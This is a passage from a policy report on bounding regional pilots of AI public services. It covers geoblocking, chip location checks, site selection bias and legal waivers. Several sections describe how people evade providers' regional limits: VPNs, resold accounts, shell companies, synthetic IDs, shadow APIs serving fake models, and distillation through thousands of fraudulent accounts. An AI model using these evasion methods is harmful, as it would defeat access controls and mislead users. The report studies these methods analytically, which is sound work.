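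*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a way to check a chip's location using the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away. Slow networks make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look nearer only if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. The method suits countries better than regions, because a region of a million people may be only 100 km across, and a chip just over the border would pass.

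| Method | What it holds in | What it lets out |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi geofence | The car's actions | Recordings |
| Internet address check | Casual users | Anyone with a VPN, all outputs and remote actions |
| Phone and payment checks | Users who won't buy a local number or card | Users who will, all outputs and remote actions |
| Identity check | Users, if they don't share accounts | Rented accounts, all outputs and remote actions |
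| Licence | Law-abiding firms | Anyone the law can't reach |
| Isolated local servers | Users, computation, outputs and actions | Whatever an insider carries out, including the weights |
| Chip location check | Computation on that chip | Remote users, outputs, actions, and weights copied to other chips |

### What happened when countries lost access to ChatGPT

The best direct evidence about regional blocks comes from scientists' writing. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries, and early users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) studied whether scientists in the excluded countries used ChatGPT less. They gathered 233,997 preprints (papers posted before journal review) from the biomedical servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, and a random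 sample of 106,357 from arXiv, which mostly covers computer science, physics and mathematics. The preprints dated from spring 2019 to March 2024.

To detect ChatGPT use, the researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts from before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. This was feasible because early ChatGPT had verbal habits, such as frequent use of "delve". On abstracts held back for testing, the classifier wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of the untouched biomedical ones and missed 3.7 percent of the polished ones. For arXiv, the error rates were 3.9 and 7.3 percent. The classifier did not do significantly worse on abstracts by authors from the excluded countries, which matters because commercial detectors have a reputation for wrongly flagging the work of people who write English as a second language.

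By August 2023, about 12.6 percent of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT use, and the abstract reports "7.7% higher usage in restricted countries". That figure is almost certainly in percentage points, though the abstract doesn't specify. In the regressions, the gap was 7.9 points for biomedical preprints and 2.2 points for arXiv, while a relative increase of 7.7 percent would be less than one point. The estimate was about 22 percent for preprints from China, compared with 11 percent for those from countries where ChatGPT was legal.

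The paper has since appeared in *Quantitative Science Studies*. The new abstract, which Price (2025) reproduced in *Journal Article*, keeps both figures but softens the conclusion slightly. The preprint's claim that restricting ChatGPT by geography "has proven ineffective" in science became a claim that the restrictions "appear ineffective".

The caution is justified. Over 80 percent of the preprints from excluded countries came from China, so this is mostly a study of Chinese scientists, who have a strong reason to want help with English. Bao and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found about 2 points more use where OpenAI offered no access. That helps a little, but it is still largely a comparison of China with its neighbours, and Chinese demand may have been greater. High use under a block also doesn't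 prove that the block did nothing, because use might have been higher still without it.

In the first ten weeks, before Google announced a rival in February 2023, scientists in the excluded countries did not yet use ChatGPT more than others. The main analysis shows no gap for biomedical preprints and a shortfall of 2.1 points on arXiv that is not statistically significant. An appendix instead classifies papers by the country of the first or last author, which gives a significant arXiv shortfall of 2.5 to 2.9 points. Part of this is probably an artefact, because the classifier already flagged 1.7 points fewer arXiv preprints from the excluded countries before ChatGPT existed. The block may have slowed adoption for a couple of months, but the evidence for this is weak.

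A second test came in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from about 1 April 2023 until late that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. According to its abstract, Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days of the block and then recovered.

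The halving refers only to the chance that a user published a release, which is a packaged version of a program ready to install. Only about 2.4 percent of users recorded one on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, but three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change. Users who listed no affiliation showed no effect.

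A year later the same two economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured whether each user did any productive work on a given day. The ban had no significant overall effect on Italian developers' output. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed slightly fewer issues (reported bugs and requests).

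The two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions because almost everything in the design changed, including the sample, the comparison countries, the way of dividing users and, most importantly, the outcome. The first paper's finding was always fragile because it was one significant result among many and concerned a rare event. For the second paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. In 2023 they thought that developers had lost time getting round the ban, but in 2024 they suggested that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing novices down. The second study is clearly better evidence, though data from four working days before Easter can't establish much about productivity.

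The finding that people evaded the ban held up in the revision. Both papers report that searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's address, jumped within days. Neither had direct data on VPN use, and many employers forbid such tools on work machines, so nobody knows what fraction of Italians kept using ChatGPT.

### Resale and identity checks since 2025

These were free consumer services with weak checks. Companies have since tightened access considerably, and a resale market has developed in response.

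In spring 2025, American models were sold openly on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, according to Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China*. The most popular seller of Claude had over 50,000 transactions. A month of Claude's paid tier through a copycat website cost about $9, less than half of Anthropic's own price. Resellers lowered their prices by registering developer accounts in bulk for the free credit and by buying other people's unused quota. Beijing had explicitly banned ChatGPT, and its sellers for a time listed it as a book about ChatGPT.

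Larger customers from excluded regions kept their access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, as Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged in September 2025. Anthropic tightened its rules, but the next summer Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. By October, resellers were setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

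Anthropic began checking identities in April 2026. It does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs, according to its support page, and an outside company, Persona, holds the document and the selfie. EconoTimes collected reports from users who had shown Chinese passports, some of whom lost access while others kept it. Anthropic has published no totals for checks or closures. Antipov (2026) reported in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that by late November, sellers were offering synthetic documents and recruiting real people to front accounts.

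Nobody has measured how much use the checks prevent, but the trade in access survived their first months. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its about 30 tenants were selling access to Claude. This is only one person's account of one building. A grey market can also flourish even if the block stops most people, since people have little reason to pay resellers for access they can get legally.

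Unofficial services that get around a model's regional limits don't always supply the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which claim to pass a program's requests on to a well-known model regardless of where the user is. They found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers, most of them by researchers in places with restricted access. They then tested 24 connections from three of the services by comparing each model's answers with the fingerprint of the genuine model, and eleven failed. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official channel and about 37 percent through the shadow services.

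If a pilot handles medical requests, patients in the next region might pay for what they believe is the government's tested medical agent and get something much worse. The pilot could be blamed for this harm, which occurs outside the boundary and which the sponsor would not think to look for.

A pilot would attract more of this trade if people could do more with a borrowed account. If the benefits agent can only process the account holder's own claim, an outsider has little reason to rent one. If it runs on a general model that will also write code, the account is worth money, and some of the region's million residents will sell theirs. Strict document checks would discourage that, but they could also exclude people who claim benefits, who are probably more likely than most to have only a temporary paper ID. A sponsor can avoid much of this problem by limiting what the service does.

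### What a leaky boundary costs

Staging still avoids nearly as much harm if a small share of outsiders gain access to the system. Suppose 2 percent of the 49 million people outside the region do. That is 980,000 people, about as many as the pilot serves, but the exposed share of the country rises only from 2 to 4 percent. With good monitoring and mostly containable harm (d = 0.8, c = 0.9), the share of harm that staging avoids falls from 71 to 69 percent. If a fifth of outsiders gained access, it would fall to 56 percent.

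This holds only for harm that grows with numbers, so it does not cover cyberattacks.

The damage to learning is greater. Evaluators would think they were watching a million users when there were two million, and a hidden user who came to harm would have good reason not to report it. Evaluators could also no longer use the rest of the country to see what happens without the service. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study that uses the Italian ban, explains that if some people evade a ban, averaging over everybody understates its effect. If a fifth of Italians had kept using ChatGPT, a comparison with France would have shown four-fifths of the true effect. The study used only the first week of the ban, to limit the time people had to find a way round it.

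A model's abilities can leave the boundary through its outputs, which outsiders can use to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in the story, since it lobbies for export controls, but it gives specific reasons for each attribution, such as request data that matched the profiles of senior laboratory staff.

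A limit on answers per account would help a regional pilot here. Anthropic's figures average roughly 700 answers per account, more than a resident would need for help with a benefit claim and a sore throat.

### Remote computing and open weights

Until recently, American controls on AI chips mostly restricted where exporters could ship them. A Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. A location check would have confirmed that the chips were where their licences allowed, even if they were being used to train a model owned by a Chinese company.

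In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule to close this gap. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes it as part of a wider clampdown on tactics that China's developers had long relied on. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reported that the rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule in effect regulates who uses a chip as well as where it is, so enforcement depends on data centres knowing their customers. Shell companies like those that already sign contracts for Claude could presumably do the same for chips.

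A pilot's servers and users can be in different places. Servers in the region can answer anyone on earth unless someone checks who is using them, while servers a thousand kilometres away can be limited to the region's residents. A promise to keep the system "in the region" might refer to either the servers or the users, so the pilot's rules should specify both. Keeping the servers in the region is mostly useful for keeping patients' records there, and their location hardly matters for preventing harm to users.

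All the checks above depend on an operator who can refuse a request. When a model's weights are open, no one has to go through an operator, because anyone can download the model, run it on their own or rented machines, retrain it to drop its safeguards, and pass it on without sending the developer a request.

The licence for an open-weight model can still restrict use by region. In 2024 Meta withheld the licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model from people and companies based in the European Union. A careful German firm would have complied, but copies of a published file are as easy to download in Germany as anywhere else. A bounded pilot of an open-weight model can therefore test how one region's clinics and offices cope with it, which may be worth knowing, but it cannot keep the model inside that region.

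This also affects pilots of closed models. If an open model of similar ability is already in circulation, a boundary around the closed one can contain only the harms that come from the official service, such as wrongly refused claims. The same limit applies if a distilled copy appears halfway through the pilot, even if no one in the region has done anything wrong.

### How permeable to make the pilot

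An agent that handles claims has to communicate across the boundary to do its job, although this section has so far treated the boundary as something to seal. The agent may need to confirm earnings with an employer in the capital, or request a patient's scan from a specialist hospital in the next region.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe "sandbox economies", markets in which AI agents trade and coordinate with one another. They classify these markets by whether somebody designed them or they simply emerged, and by their permeability, which is how freely they trade with the established human economy. Money and mistakes pass in both directions between a permeable economy and the human one, while failures in an impermeable economy stay inside it. The researchers expect that, on current trends, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge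 unplanned, and they want people to design such markets deliberately instead.

A bounded pilot is a designed economy of this kind, and its sponsor can set the permeability separately for each type of traffic. The benefits agent might be allowed to read tax records from the whole country but change only the region's records. It might pay residents automatically, while a human clerk approves every payment to an outside account. Engineers can enforce such rules with a list of the computers the agent may contact, which limits its actions more directly than checking who its users are.

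Low permeability makes the pilot less realistic. Organised fraudsters mostly live elsewhere and would attack a national service from the first day, but they cannot reach a sealed pilot. Other people's agents are also shut out. After a national launch, landlords, insurers and claims-management firms would use their own software to deal with the benefits agent, and some of the worst failures may come from those interactions. Ordinary residents also commute across the boundary, fall ill on holiday and share custody of children with somebody in another region. A sealed service either fails these residents or sends them back to a clerk, so the evaluators learn little about the awkward cases.

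Sealing a pilot therefore tends to raise the containable share c and lower the detection probability d. Since the harm avoided depends on c × d, a tighter boundary can make the country less safe. Suppose a sealed pilot has c = 0.9 but misses most of the fraud, so d = 0.4. It avoids about 35 percent of the expected harm from a faulty system, while a more open pilot with c = 0.6 and d = 0.8 avoids about 47 percent. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion would reverse if opening the boundary added a danger that the sealed version lacked, such as an agent with free access to the internet.

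The sponsor can widen the service's access in stages. The service could start with regional records only, then gain read access to national ones, then make payments across the border up to a daily limit, and deal with other firms' agents last. If fraud jumps in the month after payments begin, evaluators have good reason to suspect the payments. But each stage takes time, so the last and most realistic one may run for only a few weeks before the pilot ends.

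## Choosing the pilot site

Even a pilot with a tight boundary can mislead officials if the region inside it does not resemble the rest of the country. Site selection bias is the error that arises when pilot sites differ from other places in ways that change the result. If the pilot tests an AI agent that handles benefit claims, short waiting lists and tidy computer records probably matter a good deal, while a difference such as residents' height does not.

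Evaluators may count every error correctly and get a result that is true of the pilot region but wrong everywhere else. Bouyamourn (2025), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, points out that they cannot diagnose this problem from the experiment's results. They need to know something about the places where they did not experiment.

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) gives an example from surgery. In the 1990s two large trials tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. To protect patients, the organisers admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. The operation did fairly well, and its use nearly doubled. Researchers then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, so drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. The organisers had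 good reasons to start with the best surgeons, but the trials couldn't show what would happen with other surgeons.

### How China chose its sites

The largest study of how a government picks sites is *Policy Experimentation in China*, by the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang. They collected 19,812 official documents issued between 1980 and 2020 and sorted them into 633 experiments run by 98 central ministries and commissions. Their detailed figures come from a 2021 working paper, but the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025 keeps the three main findings. Most experiments took place in favoured localities, local politicians made efforts there that nobody repeated in the national rollout, and the central government did not fully allow for this when it judged the results.

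Wang and Yang found that in 80.7 percent of experiments, the host localities had a higher average GDP per person in the year before the trial than localities that took no part. Random choice would have given a figure near half. The difference was statistically significant at the 10 percent level in 50.5 percent of experiments. If the central government had first chosen a province, Wang and Yang compared counties only within that province. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, tells ministries that sites "should be fairly representative".

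Two innocent explanations for this bias fit the evidence poorly. Ministries may have chosen rich cities because complicated policies need capable local governments, but the bias was slightly stronger for simpler policies. They may also have used rich cities as showcases for policies they had already settled on, but the bias was stronger when the government had set no timetable for a national rollout, which is when it had most to learn.

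Local leaders' careers explain more of the bias towards richer places. Leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3 percent more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one were no more likely to be promoted. To separate a leader's ambition from a city's wealth, Wang and Yang followed the same cities over time as leaders aged or moved on. A city joined more experiments when its leader had better prospects of promotion. Patronage also played a part: when someone who had once worked in a province became a minister, that ministry's experiments in the province rose by 28.8 percent. Misaligned incentives like these account for nearly half of the bias.

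The government also avoided places with recent unrest. A sponsor who did the same with the benefits agent would leave out regions where people distrust officials and may be quickest to challenge a wrong refusal.

To measure effort, Wang and Yang compared a host county's spending in the experiment's field, such as farming, with its spending in other fields that year, with spending in the same field elsewhere, and with its own past spending. Each experiment raised spending in its field by about 5 percent, and by more where the leader had stronger career incentives. Counties that had not hosted the trial showed no such increase when the policy went national. Five percent is modest, but spending figures don't include the time and attention that an ambitious mayor gives to a trial.

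Wang and Yang also tested whether the central government mistakes luck for success. Chinese counties earn revenue by converting farmland for building. Changes in national interest rates shift the demand for building land, and the effect on a county's revenue depends on how much of its land is flat enough to build on. Neither interest rates nor the slope of the land has any bearing on whether a new crop insurance scheme, for example, is a good idea. Yet when such a windfall doubled a host county's land revenue, the policy being tested there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. A change of leader during the trial had a larger effect. If the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the predecessor's, the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points.

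In the system's defense, extra money may sometimes let a pilot show that a policy is sound when a poorer county would have botched it. But most of the counties that later had to carry out the policy had no windfall.

For experiments that went national, the effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller outside the trial sites than inside them. Site selection explains only part of this gap. The extra effort and other changes that come with a larger programme also contribute. Counties that resembled the trial sites gained most from the national policy, so routinely testing in rich places tends to produce policies that suit rich places. These findings do not show that China would have done better without experiments, a comparison that Wang and Yang did not attempt.

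### The first ten sites of an energy programme

Chinese officials had reasons to choose pilot sites that were likely to succeed. Allcott's study of an American energy programme shows that site selection can produce a large bias even when hardly anyone is trying to choose such sites.

On behalf of electricity suppliers, the company Opower sends households a letter that compares their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. Opower ran nearly all its programmes as randomised trials, because it is easy to leave some households off a mailing list. By February 2013 it had run 111 trials at 58 suppliers, covering 8.6 million households. The letter was nearly the same everywhere, so differences in the results had to come mainly from the places and the people.

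In the first ten trials the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 percent. Allcott used detailed records for 508,000 households in these trials to predict the results of the next 101 trials. He predicted savings of about 1.92 percent by assuming that the effect varied linearly with household characteristics, such as electric heating or house size, and 1.67 percent by instead giving more weight to households typical of the later sites. The later sites actually averaged 1.26 percent, so the predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, or about a third to a half of the true effect. In a national programme, the error would have overstated the first year's savings by $560–920 million.

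Adjusting for household characteristics made the straight-line prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved more, and the later sites had many more of them, so the adjustment raised the estimate. Predictions for individual sites were uncorrelated with the actual results.

Allcott traced the decline to several causes. Many suppliers began with the heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save. On average, each group a supplier added saved 0.09 points less than the one before. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas also tended to sign up first, and their customers responded more strongly. Investor-owned suppliers mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they took less notice of the company's letters.

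Only the choice of heavy users was deliberate targeting. Opower's founders had approached between 50 and 100 suppliers to get their first ten, and neither side knew much about where the letters would work best. The supplier characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later suppliers, so using them to correct the early results in advance would have missed most of it.

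### Where selection did less damage

Results from other programmes have generalised better to other places. *Policy Experimentation in China* reports that Michael Gechter and Rachael Meager found limited site selection bias in trials started by two research organisations, the Jameel Poverty Action Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action. The trials tested microcredit (small loans to poor people) and cash payments to families who meet conditions such as sending their children to school.

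This conflicts less with Allcott's work than it seems to. Allcott found that microcredit lenders that hosted trials differed from other microcredit lenders in six of the eight characteristics examined. The hosts were older and larger, for example. But if a loan does about as much good from one lender as from another, it doesn't matter much which lender the researchers choose. The effects of the energy letters varied more from place to place. The effects of an AI agent that depends on local records, clinics and people's willingness to use it probably vary by place too, though nobody has run enough regional trials to know.

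Evidence from American states also runs against the Chinese pattern. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) traced 602 state policies over seven decades and found that measures of a state's capacity did not predict which states would introduce new ones. An earlier version, with more than 700 policies, reported that larger and richer states were only slightly more likely to innovate. So the Chinese pattern is not universal, and it seems to depend on a central government that assigns both the experiments and the promotions.

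Since 1990, however, a state's political leaning has predicted whether it introduces partisan laws. If AI in public services becomes a party issue, the first regions to adopt it will probably be those whose leaders and voters already favor it. DellaVigna and Kim's evidence is also about which states adopt policies first, so it cannot show whether the policies worked equally well in the states that followed.

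Site selection can also be biased towards disadvantaged places. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) reports that trials in American education tend to use districts that are larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average. A government therefore cannot correct for the bias by taking a standard percentage off every pilot result. It has to find out how its own sites differ from the rest.

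### Who offers to host, and who waits

Volunteers usually expect to gain something. Chinese officials expected promotion, but that incentive has changed. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses 3.7 million policy documents from 2004 to 2020 to trace where policies began and how they spread. Before 2013, an official who was one standard deviation more innovative than average had about 8 percent better promotion prospects. After 2013 this advantage disappeared, and officials gained about as much from complying quickly and thoroughly with central orders as they once had from innovating. A central ministry that wanted to test an AI service would probably still find eager hosts, but most would volunteer to please the ministry.

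Luo and colleagues also found that differences between officials explained five times as much of the variation in innovation as differences between cities. They could separate the two because China moves its officials around, which let them compare the same official in different cities and the same city under different officials. A pilot region can therefore seem typical even if the official in charge, such as its director of social services, is very untypical.

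Other hosts want jobs and investment, and some offer loose rules to get them. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had not obtained a testing permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, where the governor had publicly welcomed them. Arizona required no such permit and, unlike California, did not require companies to report crashes during testing. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and the governor suspended the company's tests. When places compete for a pilot by demanding less of the company, they are likely to lower both the burden of taking part and the detection probability d.

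Some volunteers have better prospects than the sites that decline. *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings* (Ahlin, 2023) considers an experimenter who needs a willing site for a risky treatment. Each site forecasts how the treatment would work there, and the sites that expect a good result are more likely to agree. If the forecasts are at all accurate, the experimenter ends up with sites where the treatment works unusually well. For the benefits agent, the regions that decline may be the ones whose staff expect it to do poorly because they know that half the old case files are on paper.

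Any region also has a good reason to wait for another to host the pilot. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that politicians who want to be re-elected have little reason to take risks when they can copy what works elsewhere. Suppose the invented country has fifty regions of a million people each, and that hosting causes a region 10 units of harm through errors and disruption, while the knowledge gained brings every region 1 unit of benefit. The country gains 50 units of benefit for 10 of harm, but the host bears all the harm and gets only 1 unit of benefit. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, complain that the old picture of states as laboratories still dominates American debate, although scholars increasingly recognise both this free riding and politicians' aversion to risk.

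*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which districts with different preferences decide whether to experiment and which policy to try. Everyone would learn most if the districts tried similar policies, because each could then use the others' results. But the districts choose policies that are too far apart, because a district whose policy is less useful to its neighbours leaves them with less to copy and more reason to experiment themselves. Callander and Harstad propose a central government that lets districts experiment first and then imposes a common policy. A district that wants its own policy chosen then has reason to try one that would suit the others.

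A central government could also pay the host. But if the money goes into the service, the pilot will test a better-funded service than the rest of the country will get. The government should therefore pay for something unrelated, such as roads, and hold spending on the service to the amount planned for the national version.

### Choosing by lot or by design

Drawing lots keeps ambition and favouritism from influencing the choice of site. Ambition can influence the choice when localities volunteer, and Wang and Yang found that sites were less typical when volunteering was allowed. Having ministries assign sites leaves room for favouritism, and Wang and Yang found that patronage influenced selection almost entirely through assigned sites.

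Choosing a pilot site by lottery does not remove chance error, which is most of the problem when there is only one site. Opower's results had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points across sites. A single site chosen at random would typically have missed the average by about that much, which is as large as the bias of the first ten sites taken together. Ten sites chosen at random would typically have missed by only about 0.14 points. Allcott also checked how predictions would have improved as results were added in the order the sites actually joined. The error stayed larger than with random selection until only the last 10 to 30 of the 111 sites remained.

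Sponsors can improve on a plain lottery by first sorting eligible sites into groups, for example by income or distance from a hospital, and then drawing from each group. Survey researchers do the same with people. The method requires data on every eligible site, and the chosen sites must agree to take part. When the US government evaluated its job-training programme in the 1980s, the evaluators hoped to select sites at random within groups. They approached 200 sites, and 16 agreed. A national government has an advantage if it can require a region to host the pilot.

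If the budget covers only a few sites, deliberately choosing varied ones may work better than drawing lots. The best-known method for this is synthetic purposive sampling, developed by the political scientists Naoki Egami and Diana Lee. In Bouyamourn's account, the researcher lists the characteristics of all candidate sites and looks for a small set such that each site left out resembles some weighted average of the chosen ones. For example, a region with a middling income and a few remote villages might resemble an average that gives three-quarters of the weight to a suburban pilot site and one-quarter to a mountainous one. The method penalises choosing very unusual sites, and it limits the prediction error as long as the effect changes smoothly with the listed characteristics.

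*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler rule for cases where effects may differ a lot between places. For each pair of places, the sponsor sets an upper limit on how much the effect could differ. It then picks the pilot sites that minimize the total of the limits between each place and the site most like it. Each place relies only on the result from that site. Averaging several sites would reduce random error but bring in results from less similar places. If the invented country can afford one site, this rule selects the most typical region. If it can afford two, the rule might select a typical city and a typical rural area.

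A sponsor may worry that the places where the policy is later adopted will differ from the candidate sites in a particular way, such as by being poorer. The sponsor can then use Bouyamourn's method, which selects sites that keep the worst-case error small if that difference exists. In simulations based on trials of class size in Tennessee and microcredit in Morocco, the method had lower average error than existing methods when the difference was present.

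It is unclear how much better these designs are than a lottery. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used data from South Asia and found large losses from basing policy on randomly chosen sites instead of the best ones. It also found large losses from choosing the sites with the largest expected effects, which is roughly what a sponsor who wants a success does. But in a comparison on microcredit data in *AExGym* (2024), a set of tests for experimental methods, random choice beat a standard optimal design at predicting whether the effect would be positive or negative at sites outside the experiment.

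These comparisons use different methods, so their results do not directly contradict each other. All the designs depend on knowing which characteristics change the effect. For a new AI service, the sponsor will mostly be guessing, so it seems sensible to group sites by these guesses and then choose at random within each group.

### Reweighting the pilot's results

Suppose the government has already run its pilot in an untypical region. It can still correct for differences that it has measured. In the invented country, the agent makes errors in 1 percent of cases in areas with good clinics and complete records, and in 4 percent of cases elsewhere. In the pilot region, 80 percent of people live in well-served areas, so evaluators see an overall error rate of

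0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%.

In the country as a whole, only 30 percent of people live in well-served areas. A national launch would produce

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 4% = 3.1%.

If everyone has one case a year, a minister who relied on the pilot's overall figure would expect 800,000 errors nationwide and get 1.55 million, even if nobody had miscounted and the software worked just as it did in the pilot.

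The correction is to take the error rate for each kind of area from the pilot and the share of each kind of area from the national census. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when such a correction is valid, and their transport formula states it in general:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z), summed over all values of z.

Here x is the intervention (the agent handles the case), y is the outcome (an error), and z is the kind of area. The "do" means that somebody introduced the intervention deliberately. P refers to the pilot region and P\* to the country.

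The formula requires the pilot to include some of every kind of area. A region with only well-served areas would provide no error rate for the other kinds. The formula also requires that places with the same z respond the same way. The poorly served villages in the pilot region may be half an hour from an excellent hospital, while those elsewhere are four hours from any hospital. If the true error rate in the more remote villages is 6 percent, the national figure is close to 4.5 percent, and no one could discover this by reweighting the pilot's data.

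Opower's results show that this is a practical danger. Allcott's second prediction was a reweighting of this sort, and it was still a third too high. One of the things that mattered was who owned the supplier, which is the same for every household a supplier serves. A pilot in a single region has an extreme form of this problem, because the regional health authority, the local newspapers and the quality of the benefits office do not vary at all. To learn whether they matter, the sponsor needs at least two regions, each large enough to have its own hospital and benefits office so that it still adapts as a community.

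Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate then relies heavily on the smaller group. Suppose evaluators check 1,000 cases at random in the pilot region. Only about 200 come from poorly served areas, and about eight of those contain errors. The national estimate is then 3.1 percent, with a margin of about 1.9 points either way. If the evaluators instead check 800 cases from poorly served areas and 200 from the others, the margin falls to about 1.0 point for the same amount of work. This is one of the easiest improvements a sponsor can make, but it has to be planned before the checking starts.

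### Hard sites and easy sites

Sponsors often have to choose between starting where the system is likely to do well and starting where it is likely to struggle. Success in an easy region is weak evidence, because even a mediocre service might succeed there, but failure there is a strong reason to stop. The reverse is true in a hard region, since a service that works among scattered villages with poor records will probably work in the suburbs, while failure in the villages may only mean that the service needs better records.

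The easy site should come first when an error could kill someone or do other lasting damage and nobody yet knows whether the system works at all. Local staff there can catch mistakes, and a good hospital is nearby. This part of the reasoning behind the carotid artery trials was sound. The sponsor should use the easy site to check basic safety, but should not let its results settle the national decision.

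A hard site should come first when errors are mild and reversible, the system already works in ordinary conditions, and the open question is whether it works for everyone. Routine benefit claims mostly fit this description. In a region of a million people where only 20 percent are well served, the error rate would be 3.4 percent, or 34,000 errors a year, compared with 16,000 in the easy region. The benefits office could correct most of the 18,000 additional errors, and the government would quickly discover the 4 percent error rate among people who are not well served, in thousands of cases, before fifty times as many people depended on the service.

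The additional errors would fall on people whom the state already serves badly and who may be less able to complain. Evaluators in a hard region therefore have to look for errors themselves, because a low number of complaints there is weak evidence that the service is making few errors. The government should also keep enough clerks to take over if the service fails.

A service that handles both benefits and medical requests is probably best piloted briefly in an easy region and then for longer in a hard one, with no national decision until evaluators have results from both. China's reform of county finances followed roughly this course. The reform let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the layer of government between them, and it began in richer counties, whose economies benefited. Over more than a decade, the trial spread to 1,246 counties, including many poorer ones, and Wang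 and Yang found that the poorer counties did worse under it. They calculated that a national version would have had winners and losers but no net benefit. The trial ended in 2015, and the government did not extend the reform nationwide.

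## Getting legal permission and residents' consent

The law may forbid a pilot even in a region that resembles the rest of the country. In most places only a licensed clinician may renew a prescription, and many benefits systems require an official to make the final decision on a claim. Before the hypothetical service can handle any cases, someone with authority has to suspend these rules, change them, or find a way to test the service within them.

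There are four main ways to do it:

- In a negotiated waiver, a regulator signs a contract with one firm and promises not to enforce named rules against it.
- A regulatory sandbox is a standing programme that firms apply to join. Some sandboxes modify the law, while others mostly offer advice and protection from fines.
- Supervised real-world testing lets a firm try an unapproved system on people who have agreed to it, under a plan that an authority has accepted.
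- A zone with its own statute changes the law for every firm inside it.

The forms overlap. Utah calls its programme a sandbox, but each pilot in it depends on a separately negotiated waiver.

### How Utah grants an exception

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which the legislature amended in 2026, a company can ask the office for temporary relief from a state rule. The company has to show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that it can monitor the risks, and that the benefits to consumers may outweigh them. Every agreement must set out safeguards, disclosures, reports and limits on use, which can include the number and location of users. The first term lasts at most 12 months. The office can extend it twice, and can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

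Both the office and the head of the agency that regulates the field must sign a waiver. For medical services, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes several rounds of review before anyone signs. Independent clinicians and a working group of the state's medical board comment on the proposal, and the company revises it, for example by removing drugs or adding conditions under which the software must hand a case to a doctor.

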